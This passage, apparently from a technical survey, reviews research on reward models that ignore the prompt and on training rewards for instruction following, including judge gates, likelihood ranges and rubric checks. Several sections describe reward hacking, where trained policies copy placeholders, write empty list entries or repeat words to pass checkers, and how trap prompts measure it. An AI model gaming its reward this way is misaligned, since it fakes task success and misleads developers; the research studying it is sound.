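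The equation comes from an objective based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one random variable tells you about another. Mao and colleagues turn each part of the gap into a random verdict, using σ to set the probability of each outcome. The verdict from the prompt-related part must have no mutual information with the model's preference averaged over prompts. The verdict from the prompt-free part must have no more mutual information with the model's full preference than with that average.

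These two conditions have a useless solution in which the prompt-related gap is infinite and its verdict never varies, so the gap carries no information. To exclude this solution, the objective also makes the prompt-related verdict as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset. Mao and colleagues prove that a split satisfying the ½ equation for every pair is optimal, so they don't need to train a second model to find it.

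With two equally weighted prompts, the solution is halfway between the two gaps. For A and B in the table, the insensitive model's gap of 2.5 splits into 2.45 prompt-free and 0.05 prompt-related, while the sensitive model's splits into 1.1 and 1.4. These figures depend on the weights. If the bridge prompt had all the weight, the whole 2.5 would count as prompt-free for both models.

In principle, the weight of a prompt is the probability that it produced the two responses. Developers can compute this if they have the model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and split the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts, so the size of the prompt-free part depends partly on how they choose the weights.

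The algorithm uses the split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, it computes the prompt-free gap for a batch of pairs, sorts the gaps into a low and a high cluster, and updates the model only on pairs below a moving threshold between the clusters. It returns the other pairs to the pool a limited number of times, in case they become useful later. A pair with a low or negative prompt-free gap is worth training on because the update must either improve how the model scores the match between prompt and response or correct a prompt-independent bias about the responses. When the prompt-free gap is already high, more training may only widen it.

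On a dataset where the longer response won 80% of the time, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, from 50.6% to 55.8%. In a harder test, Mao and colleagues took half of a public preference dataset, added a copy of each pair with its label reversed, and appended an instruction to the copy's prompt that justified the reversal, such as "Give a response that is as short as possible." A model that used the prompt could learn from both versions. Adding the copies lowered accuracy under ordinary training from 52.0% to 46.4%, while the selective method reached 51.6%. But the method favoured the original pairs, so it may have recovered accuracy partly by training less on the copies.

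On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 66% to 75% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The policy's results also improved. When a reward model chose the best of 32 responses, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.7% with the selective method and 35.8% with ordinary training.

RewardBench doesn't swap prompts, so its scores are only indirect evidence that the models had begun to use the prompt. The method's aim is also somewhat too strict. Some of the gap between A and B that doesn't depend on the prompt is justified, because B is a poor response to almost any prompt.

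### Masking, removing and editing the prompt

Removing part of the prompt can also show how much a reward model relies on it. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences between replies in a conversation. They deleted more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still scored the preferred reply higher.

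| Share of the context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Deleting 90% of the context lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 3.52 percentage points. Its accuracy was still 18.5 points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 22 points above with the full context.

This figure shows that the model made little use of the earlier conversation, which is weaker than showing that it ignored the request. The deletions began with the oldest text, so in a long conversation the user's latest message may have survived until almost the end. Dou and colleagues also found that the information relevant to judging a reply tends to come late in the context. Even people might often guess the better reply without seeing the question, especially when one reply is rude or incoherent.

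Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. These models learn from solutions labeled right or wrong instead of Bradley–Terry pairs. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model chose one, and Xu and colleagues recorded how often the choice was correct. They repeated the test with the question removed from the reward model's input, and with a question from a different problem in its place.

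| Solutions from, and reward model | No selection | Question present | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B; Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B; Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B; Llama 3.1 8B outcome model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The figures are average accuracy over four sets of problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the field has overstated the role of understanding the problem. But the last column shows that the Llama reward model lost all the benefit of selection when given the wrong question, which could not have happened if its scores didn't depend on the question.

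A more likely explanation for the small effect of removing the prompt is that a worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem, so a reward model can infer much of the question from the solution. Removing the prompt therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores it from one that can do without it. Swapping in a wrong question is the better test because it contradicts the quantities in the solution.

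A finer version of the swap edits one detail of the prompt. In the bridge example, the tester could change "fell in 1940" to "was rebuilt in 1950" and see whether A, which explains the collapse, loses its lead. Dou and colleagues edited conversations by hand so that a previously suitable reply no longer fit, and the reward stayed high. In the case that illustrates their paper, it rose from 2.87 to 2.95. They give examples but no failure rate. Xu and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced the numbers in mathematics questions with random ones. This moved the scores more than either of their other two changes to the question. A reward model trained to check answers may therefore be sensitive to the kind of detail that one trained on conversational preferences misses.

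### Similar instructions with different right answers

Random swaps are often an easy test, since few good answers about bridges resemble answers about refrigerators. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a harder one by pairing instructions that look alike but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. They call these pairs contrast instructions. A program finds them in existing datasets by keeping pairs whose numerical representations are similar but not almost identical.

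Call the instructions x_A and x_B and their preferred responses y_A and y_B. The test has two measures:

$$C_{\text{res}}=\text{share of cases with } r(x_A,y_A)>r(x_A,y_B)$$

$$C_{\text{ins}}=\text{share of cases with } r(x_A,y_A)>r(x_B,y_A)$$

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% on the first measure and 49.4% on the second across four datasets. Human scores were 82.8% and 81.7%, but they came from three of the paper's authors voting on 100 examples.

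The low score on C_ins is weak evidence that a reward model barely uses the prompt. C_ins compares scores across two prompts, so it includes the difference between C(x_A) and C(x_B), which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain. A reward model could therefore rank the responses to every prompt perfectly and still score poorly on C_ins. Shen and colleagues point out that the training objective resembles only C_res.

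A model that ignores the prompt should score at chance on C_res, because it gives the same response the higher score under both instructions and so is right for one and wrong for the other. A weak model might also score near 50% because it can't tell RAM from ROM. But the reward model scored 47.7% on the summarization dataset, and in the paper's example from that dataset, the two summaries are about different people in different countries, so it is hard to believe that the model couldn't tell them apart.

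Shen and colleagues tried replacing words in the training responses with synonyms and averaging a response's score with the scores of similar training examples. Together these raised C_res to 57.3%, still far below the human figure. Neither change trains the model to compare the response with the prompt.

### Training on mismatched pairs

A more direct remedy is to add comparisons that can't be decided from the response alone. Let F be a sound answer to the refrigerator question. A should beat F under the bridge prompt and lose to F under the refrigerator prompt. If m is zero, the gap in one comparison is the exact negative of the gap in the other, so the model has to learn m to bring the average loss over the two below 0.693, the loss from guessing.

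*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) similarly augments the training data to fix reward models, using constructed prompt–response pairs that separate what the prompt calls for from artifacts such as length and format. This raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model from 80.61% to 84.15%. A policy trained with the help of the improved reward model had a length-adjusted score of 52.49% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.46% using the ordinary one.

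Mao and colleagues also found this gain. In their comparison, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 77% with Llama 3 and from 66% to 70% with Mistral. Their own method did better with both models, but the policies they trained by direct preference optimization scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2, at 40.6% and 39.5%, and scores varied by about a point between runs.

A model trained with random mismatches between prompts and answers can learn to reject an answer about refrigerators just by checking the topic, and will still accept an answer about ROM to a question about RAM. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses closer comparisons. Some of its added pairs differ in one quality that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and others differ mainly on the surface and are labeled as ties.

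Dou and colleagues use a language model to find the parts of a conversation that matter for judging the reply, then add a loss term that increases the reward model's attention to those parts. On prompts about helpfulness, a policy trained with this reward model won 38% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model, lost 22% and tied the rest.

### Correcting a learned template preference

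Reward models sometimes learn to favor a particular format instead of general quality. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues describe how this can happen when every training response has the format its prompt requested. The loss doesn't constrain C(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, so prompts for technical articles may end up with much higher scores than prompts for advertisements. This offset would be harmless if it depended only on the prompt, but the model processes the prompt and response as one text, so it can learn to give the bonus to the format of a technical article. An article on healthy eating may then score higher than an advertisement on the same topic, even when the prompt asked for an advertisement.

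The proposed correction, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a small output layer at the last token of the prompt. The layer predicts the average score of responses to that prompt, and an extra loss term penalizes the squared difference between this prediction and each response's score. The policy's reward is the original score minus the prediction.

Subtracting the prediction doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. The model makes the prediction at the last token of the prompt, before it has processed any of the response, so the prediction is the same for every response. In GRPO, the subtraction also leaves the advantages unchanged. It could make training less noisy in proximal policy optimization, where Wang and colleagues used it. Any change in the ranking has to come from the extra loss term, which pulls the scores of both responses toward a common value.

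Calibration changed the ranking in the paper's main example. The prompt asked for an advertising phrase, but an ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15). With calibration, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The wider results are mixed. On a benchmark for reward models, calibration alone raised accuracy on reasoning from 52.16% to 55.35% but cut accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.66% to 73.97%. The policy's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell slightly, from 3.09 to 2.98. Calibration combined with a correction for length raised that score to 3.67, so calibration seems more useful as part of a larger correction than alone.

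### Evidence from newer reward models

The swap, masking and question-removal results date from 2025, but they come from reward models in the 2024 Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The contrast-instruction test used LLaMA-7B, from 2023. The gain from RRM is the most clearly replicated finding, on models of the same generation. None of these experiments gives a failure rate for reward models released in 2025 and 2026.

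Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) models the intention in a prompt separately from artifacts unrelated to it. Mao and colleagues studied reward models that give each response a single score. They suggest that a language model shown the prompt and asked to compare both responses together may be less prone to ignoring the prompt. However, the result can depend on which response comes first.

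## Tying a structural reward back to the request

Checkers take little compute and return the same result every time, so several methods keep them and add one signal for whether the whole response answers the request. These methods don't need a list of points the response should make.

The added signal has to contain information that the checkers lack. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on checkers and similar tests.) They assume a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and look for a training rule that makes the accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely.

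Suppose the rule can use only the prompts, the responses, the checker's verdicts and the policy's own probabilities. In the bridge example, A (the sound response) and B (the hollow one) both pass the bullet check. All of this information would be the same if B were the correct answer and A the error. A rule that lowers B's probability but not A's would then do the opposite of what the developers wanted. No rule limited to this information can guarantee success in both cases, even with more verdicts from the same checker.

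In a small experiment, Moya and colleagues had Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so a response that copied the hint passed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

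They then audited accepted responses, which means revealing whether each was truly correct, and changed the direction of the update to

$$g-\lambda P\,\nabla p_{\text{err}}$$

Here g is the direction that raises the checker reward fastest, p_err is the probability of the responses that audits found wrong, and λ sets the strength of the correction. P removes the part of the correction that lies along g, so for small steps the correction doesn't slow the rise in the pass rate. Test responses were correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% of the time when a quarter were. The task had one known shortcut and the audits made no mistakes, so this setting was much easier than open-ended requests.

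### A gate on the user's intent

One way to get outside information is to have a judge decide whether the response did what the user wanted, and to give no reward if it didn't. Guo and colleagues call their version IntentCheck. The reward is

$$r(x,c,y)=g(x,y)\prod_{i=1}^{n}v_i(c_i,y)$$

where g is now the judge's verdict, 1 if the response fulfills the request and 0 otherwise, and each v is the result of one constraint test. A single failure makes the product zero, so a response that meets four of five constraints earns nothing.

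The training loop is otherwise ordinary GRPO. The policy writes five responses to each instruction. Scripts check the constraints that code can test, and a judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, uses yes/no checklists for constraints such as tone. The judge also runs IntentCheck, answering "no" unless the response meets the instruction's aims without omitting anything required, is logically coherent, suits the type of instruction, and is safe. GRPO converts the resulting zeros and ones into advantages in the usual way, and Guo and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero.

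In the bridge example, a correct judge passes A and D (the padded response) and rejects B and C (the keyword list). The rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The bullet check alone produced no update for this group, whereas the gate makes the two real answers more likely, but by the same amount. D passes because it answers the question and the IntentCheck prompt has no instruction to fail a response for including too much. The yes/no verdict also doesn't reflect that D states four of the listed points and A states three.

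A gate also makes rewards rarer. For the invented policy whose responses are 10% hollow, the checks alone reward 27% of responses, but a correct gate rewards only the 18% that are also full answers. The chance that all five responses in a group earn zero, which leaves the group with no training signal, rises from 21% to 37%.

Guo and colleagues limit this waste by selecting prompts of suitable difficulty. They add constraints to existing instructions, have a model write eight responses to each, and keep an instruction if one to four responses pass. They started with about 21,000 instructions. After five rounds, 7,324 were in this range, and another 10,772 had no passing response. They also dropped mathematics, code and reasoning tasks, for which they had no reference answers, and trained on 3,625 instructions. Keeping the hardest instructions in the training set lowered a 7-billion-parameter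 model's IFEval score from 83.7% to 79.1%.

### Trap prompts and the hack rate

To see whether the policy was still taking shortcuts, Guo and colleagues needed a measure separate from the reward. They wrote trap prompts, which they call trip wires, whose wording makes a shortcut easy. The request for a blog title in the form "<<title>>" is one of these. Each trap has its own rules for recognizing the shortcut, and the rules cover four patterns. Most of the examples below come from a model that Guo and colleagues trained without IntentCheck:

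| Pattern | What the policy does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format marker | Copies a placeholder instead of filling it | Answers a question about a basketball team with a sentence full of "[author]" and "[team]" |
| List format | Writes list entries with no content | Writes "bullet 2 - a concise question" when asked for a dialogue about technology |
| Repetition | Repeats letters or words to reach a required count | "p p p" |
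| Structural delimiter | Copies section markers instead of writing sections | Writes that Section 1 starts with "Section 1" |

The "bullet 2" response has much in common with B, which also describes the parts of an answer without supplying them.

The hack rate is the share of traps on which the policy's response matches at least one rule:

$$H(\pi)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some rule } d\in D_x \text{ matches } y_x\big]$$

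T is the set of traps, D_x is the set of rules for trap x, and y_x is the policy's response to trap x. A response counts only once, even if it matches several rules.

Guo and colleagues keep the traps out of the reward. Otherwise, the policy could earn more reward just by avoiding the specific patterns that the traps detect. A penalty for "<<title>>" might teach it to write "<<a title>>", which is just as empty but matches no rule. The hack rate would then fall without any real improvement, and the developers could no longer use it to detect hacking. Even outside the reward, the rules find only the shortcuts that someone thought of, so a policy that found a fifth kind could have a hack rate of zero.

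Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Without IntentCheck, the highest rate was 65.74%, reached when they trained Qwen2.5-7B using only scripts as the reward. Adding a KL penalty without IntentCheck still left the rate high. A judge with 7 billion parameters reduced hacking almost as much as the one with 32 billion.

A developer looking only at IFEval would have wrongly chosen the run without IntentCheck, which scored 90.0%. The best of the four models trained with the full method, a 32-billion-parameter model, rose from 79.5% to 87.4%.

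The evidence that responses became better is less direct. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over 12 tests of general ability barely changed with the larger judge, from 66.95 to 67.18, and fell to 64.70 with a judge of its own size. On WildBench, a test of open-ended requests, its score rose from 18.32 to 30.72. However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both judged responses during training and graded WildBench, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

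### A bonus above a threshold

Pyatkin and colleagues use a softer rule and a learned reward model instead of a judge. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. The score counts only if the response has earned some reward from the checkers, and scoring 12 instead of 8 adds nothing. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which combines reward-model scores with correctness checks, gives a reason for such limits: the reward model's errors can distort the reward unless the checks constrain its scores.

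Pyatkin and colleagues tested the bonus on the Tulu 3 model that had lost so much on AlpacaEval 2 under checkers alone:

| Tulu 3 model, 8 billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward-model bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus removed most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but also most of the gain on IFBench. The comparison is inexact because the run with the bonus used 8 responses per prompt, while the standard setup used 16.

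When every response passes the checks, the size of a bonus has little effect on the advantages. Suppose that a full pass is worth 1 and the reward model correctly puts A and D above the threshold and B and C below it. The rewards are 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1, the same as with the gate. A bonus of 0.1 or 0.001 would also give these advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

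Size starts to matter when some responses fail. Take the bridge prompt with the 20-word limit, and add a response E, the 19-word answer that states three of the required points. A and D are now too long. If the scorer is always right about which responses answer the request, the advantages are:

| Response | Checkers alone | Gate | Bonus of +1 or −0.5 | Bonus of +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound, too long) | −1.22 | −0.50 | −0.82 | −1.22 |
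| B (hollow) | 0.82 | −0.50 | −0.14 | 0.75 |
| C (keyword list) | 0.82 | −0.50 | −0.14 | 0.75 |
| D (padded, too long) | −1.22 | −0.50 | −0.82 | −1.22 |
| E (short and sound) | 0.82 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 0.95 |

The small bonus favors E only slightly and still makes B more likely. The gate and the large bonus strongly favor E and make B less likely. Without E in the group, the gate gives every response zero and produces no update, while the large bonus gives B and C 0.5 each and makes them more likely. A bonus can therefore reward a response that the judge considers hollow whenever the alternatives in the group fail the checks, which a gate never does.

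### Rewarding a range of likelihoods

Judges need extra computing power. Guo and colleagues ran theirs on eight GPUs in addition to those that trained the policy. Yoon and colleagues propose a signal that takes less computing power, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). They found that checker rewards leave out the likelihood of the response given the request without its constraints, and CALIF restores this term.

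The reference policy supplies this likelihood as an average over the response's tokens:

$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The model doesn't have to generate any text for this. It processes the finished response once and outputs the probability of each token.

Yoon and colleagues compare this value with two others, which they compute before training. For each prompt, the reference policy writes a response y₀ to the request with its constraints and a response y₁ to the request alone. Then they score both given the request alone:

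$$\ell_0=\ell(y_0;x),\qquad \ell_1=\ell(y_1;x)$$

The lower bound, ℓ₀, records how well the original model's response fitted the request when it also had to deal with the constraints. Training should not make this worse. The upper bound, ℓ₁, is the value for a natural answer without constraints, and a response that is even more predictable than that is unlikely to be better. The reward has three cases:

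$$r_{\text{CALIF}}=\begin{cases} r(c,y) & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ r(c,y)+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r(c,y)>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

Here r(c, y) is the share of constraints that the response meets, and α is 0.1 in the main experiments. An unlikely response keeps its checker reward but gets no bonus, and one that is too likely gets zero reward. When the sampled ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, which happens occasionally, no range earns the bonus, so a response gets only the checker reward up to ℓ₁ and zero above it.

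For the original bridge prompt, suppose that ℓ₀ is −1.6 and ℓ₁ is −0.9, and that A, B and C have likelihoods of −1.2, −3.0 and −4.5. A gets a reward of 1.1, and B and C get 1 each. D's reward depends on its kind of padding. If digressions keep D's likelihood at −1.1, it gets 1.1 like A, and the advantages are the same as with the gate. If repetition raises D's likelihood to −0.7, it gets 0, and the advantages become 0.72, 0.50, 0.50 and −1.72. The update then strongly discourages D but makes B and C more likely, because their full checker reward is now above the group's average.

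### Results of the likelihood range

Yoon and colleagues trained the same five model configurations with CALIF that they had trained with checkers alone. The averages on IFBench were:

| | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checkers alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

GPT-5.6 Sol compared the responses in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 comparisons against checkers alone, lost 222 and tied 213. Many of CALIF's responses meet the constraint and still answer the request. Asked to define four musical terms with "!?!?" in place of bullets, the CALIF-trained model used the marks and defined all four terms.

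The results may also help explain why quality falls with checkers alone. Where both the original and the trained policy met the constraint, quality changed by +0.01 points with CALIF and −1.26 with checkers alone. Where only the trained policy met it, the changes were −0.28 and −2.05. CALIF seems to have prevented the general drift towards thin responses, and the small remaining loss in quality could come from the constraints themselves.

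Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks that test content as well as form: AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. Across nine measures and five configurations, CALIF scored higher than the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checkers alone did so in 14. Some of the 40 gains are too small to mean much, such as the smallest model's format score on ComplexBench, which rose from 50.70 to 50.94 with a standard deviation of 0.93 across three runs. But most scores fell after training on checkers alone, so the overall difference between the methods is clear.

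### What happens without the bounds

If likelihood is the missing term, the obvious reward is likelihood itself. Yoon and colleagues tried this with a bonus of α times the exponential of ℓ, for responses that met at least one constraint. They also removed each bound of CALIF in turn. All of these runs used Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
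|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The direct bonus gave the lowest quality. A repeated phrase is easy to predict, so the policy wrote long, repetitive responses. Only 17.7% of the two-token sequences in its responses were distinct, compared with 71.3% before training. The bonus was small in absolute terms, about 0.02 at an average log-likelihood of −1.50 and about 0.05 at −0.68, but GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when the responses in a group have equal checker rewards.

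Removing the lower bound gave almost the same result as using checkers alone, because nearly every response that met a constraint then got the bonus, whether or not it answered the request. Without the upper bound, the policy drifted towards predictable text. Quality fell less than with the direct bonus, presumably because a response above ℓ₀ gained nothing more by becoming more predictable.

Each bound comes from a single sampled response, which could make the range unreliable. To test this, Yoon and colleagues drew eight responses of each kind and built a narrower and a wider range from the confidence intervals of their averages. Quality was 4.04 with the narrower range and 4.00 with the wider one, so the method doesn't seem to depend on which responses are sampled.

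### Comparison with a KL penalty and with judges

CALIF and the KL penalty use the same reference policy, but strengthening the penalty did not work as well as CALIF in tests by Yoon and colleagues. The penalty that restored quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, while CALIF reached 28.78 at slightly higher quality. CALIF also preserved quality across values of α from 0.001 to 1, and largely did so with β at zero.

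A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the policy with what the reference policy would write for the whole prompt, including its constraints. If the reference policy usually fails a constraint, the penalty discourages the policy from learning to meet it. CALIF scores the response against the request alone and gives all responses inside the range the same score, so the policy can change how it meets the constraint.

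A judge can provide a similar bonus. Yoon and colleagues gave the same 0.1 to responses that met at least one constraint and that a judge rated above its own average. As the judge, they used either the untrained policy itself or a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each cell gives constraint satisfaction, then response quality:

| Model | CALIF | Policy as its own judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
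| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 29.78 / 5.23 | 28.11 / 4.64 | 26.89 / 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 43.33 / 4.95 | 39.33 / 5.23 | 41.00 / 5.32 |

The judge rewards led to higher rated quality than CALIF in three of the four comparisons and lower constraint satisfaction in all four. The quality ratings are somewhat biased toward the judge rewards, since the judges in training used the same scoring prompt as the final evaluation. Across all 11 measures, including the three content benchmarks, CALIF scored higher than both judge rewards on 10 with the Tulu 3 model and on 7 with Qwen3-4B. These results don't determine which reward is better for a developer who can afford a strong judge. CALIF's clearer advantage is that it needs no second model and at most one extra pass through the reference policy for each response.

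### Costs and assumptions of the likelihood range

CALIF achieved about 43% of the improvement in constraint satisfaction that checkers alone produced. Some of the checkers' larger gain came from responses such as the single word "config", so part of the difference is not a real loss. But CALIF may also discourage good responses. Some constraints, such as a ban on repeating any word, force unusual wording, which makes a response less likely given the request alone, however well it answers. If its likelihood falls below ℓ₀, the response earns no more than one that passes the same checks without answering the request.

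CALIF also assumes that the reference policy already answers requests well, so it works to the extent that responses likely under that policy are good. If y₀ is hollow because the constraint was too hard for the original model, ℓ₀ will be very low and other hollow responses can earn the bonus. The result by Moya and colleagues applies here too, since the likelihoods all come from the model that training started with. They can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

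This was true often enough for the models tested (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) to keep rated quality near its starting level. But when the reference policy has a fact wrong, it can assign a higher likelihood to a false answer than to the correct one. If the policy usually gives an earthquake as the cause of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse, a bulleted answer about an earthquake can fall within the range and earn the bonus, while the true explanation may be too unlikely to earn it.

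## Ways to check that required content is present

IntentCheck and CALIF each give one signal for a whole response, so neither measures how much of the required content the response contains. A reward can measure this if someone first lists the points the request requires and a grader then checks the response for each one. A poor list directs training towards the wrong content, and a response gets credit for points it lacks if the grader checks for them poorly.

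### Writing the list

Domain experts can write the list of required content by hand. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, requires each item to be a complete sentence, so that a grader can apply it without guessing what the writer meant. Each item is worth up to 10 points, depending on its clinical importance, and an item for misleading content can subtract up to 10. The writers get several AI-generated responses to each question so they can test whether their items are clear.

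Using the same list for every prompt would take much less work than writing one for each. Such a list can require accuracy, but not content specific to one prompt, such as an explanation of what the wind did to the deck. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes these global principles from rubrics written for a single prompt. In *RubricRAG* (2026), rubrics that people had written for the specific query were consistently better at picking out a human-written response, but the test may have been easy because the other response was generated from randomly chosen rubrics.

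Training needs thousands of lists, so developers usually have a language model write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the model a question and a reference answer and ask for 7 to 20 items, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer includes a formula that gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. The formula and the recommended dose are labeled essential, the reason for giving only part of the correction is labeled important, and a remark on what the patient's base deficit means is labeled optional.

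A reference answer doesn't prevent every error. Another question from the same project is about the solubility of boric acid, and its reference answer is a single sentence. The list has seven items, and one requires the response to explain how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. That word came from the question and is probably a garbled "emulsifiers". A response that pointed out the mistake could lose credit for doing so.

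A model can also write the list from the prompt alone, but the result may only restate the prompt. To avoid this, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, have four models of different sizes answer each instruction, then have a larger model use those answers to list the ways a response could fail. Each failure becomes a yes/no requirement with a weight from 0 to 100. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, evaluators preferred these checklists 56% of the time and checklists written from the prompt alone 38% of the time.

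Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, combine several of these ideas to write lists of criteria for about 110,000 prompts. First, a model writes candidates while looking at a sample response and a set of general principles, such as testing only one thing per criterion. Then a model merges the candidates from several models, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model compares two of the best responses and adds criteria for whatever makes a response exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might lead to a stricter criterion about how efficiently the code handles an edge case. Medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each.

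### Testing a response for one point

Suppose the required point is "The wind twisted the deck until it broke." Several methods can check for it, and they differ in how much rewording they can handle.

A keyword test searches the response for a few words chosen for each required point, such as "wind" and "twist" for the point that the wind twisted the deck. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same response. But it also passes "The wind did not twist the deck", because that sentence contains both words.

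An overlap test compares the response with a reference text. The simplest version divides the number of reference words that also occur in the response by the total number of words in the reference. The ROUGE measures, long used to score summaries, extend this to sequences of words. An overlap test takes as little computation as a keyword search, but someone has to supply the reference. If the reference is "The wind twisted the deck until it broke", the response "The deck twisted the wind until it broke" contains all eight words and scores 1, although it reverses the meaning. "Gusts made the roadway writhe and tear apart" has a similar meaning to the reference but shares only one "the" with it, so it scores 1/8. Counting pairs of adjacent words lowers the score of the reversed sentence only to 5/7.

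To recognize "gusts" as wind, a grader can compare embeddings. An encoder, usually a small neural network, converts a text into a list of numbers, and its training gives texts with related meanings similar lists. The grader computes the cosine similarity between the required point's embedding u and the embedding v of each sentence in the response:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

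A required point counts as present if its highest embedding similarity to any sentence in the response is above a threshold. This takes one pass through the encoder for each sentence. Embeddings capture topics better than claims. If the required point is that the wind twisted the deck, the sentence "The wind never twisted the deck" has the same topic and nearly the same words, so a threshold low enough to accept paraphrases will often accept it too.

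An entailment test deals with this more directly. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. A model trained on labeled examples estimates the probabilities that the response entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. *EAT YOUR PRECISION* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have already used entailment in a training reward for clinical notes, to check the notes' claims against the original dialogue. Testing the whole response takes one pass per claim. Testing each sentence separately would take 64 passes for D's sixteen sentences and four points, and it can miss a point that is spread across sentences. If one sentence says that the deck was flexible and the next says that it had solid girders, neither entails the claim that the deck was flexible and had solid girders.

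Another method turns the point into a question with a known answer, such as "What twisted the deck?" and "the wind". A model tries to answer the question using only the response, and a second step compares its answer with the known one. This requires at least one generated answer and one comparison for each point. The method can give credit for something the response never claimed. For example, the keyword list C contains the bullets "Wind" and "Twisting deck", so a model that has to name a cause will probably answer "the wind".

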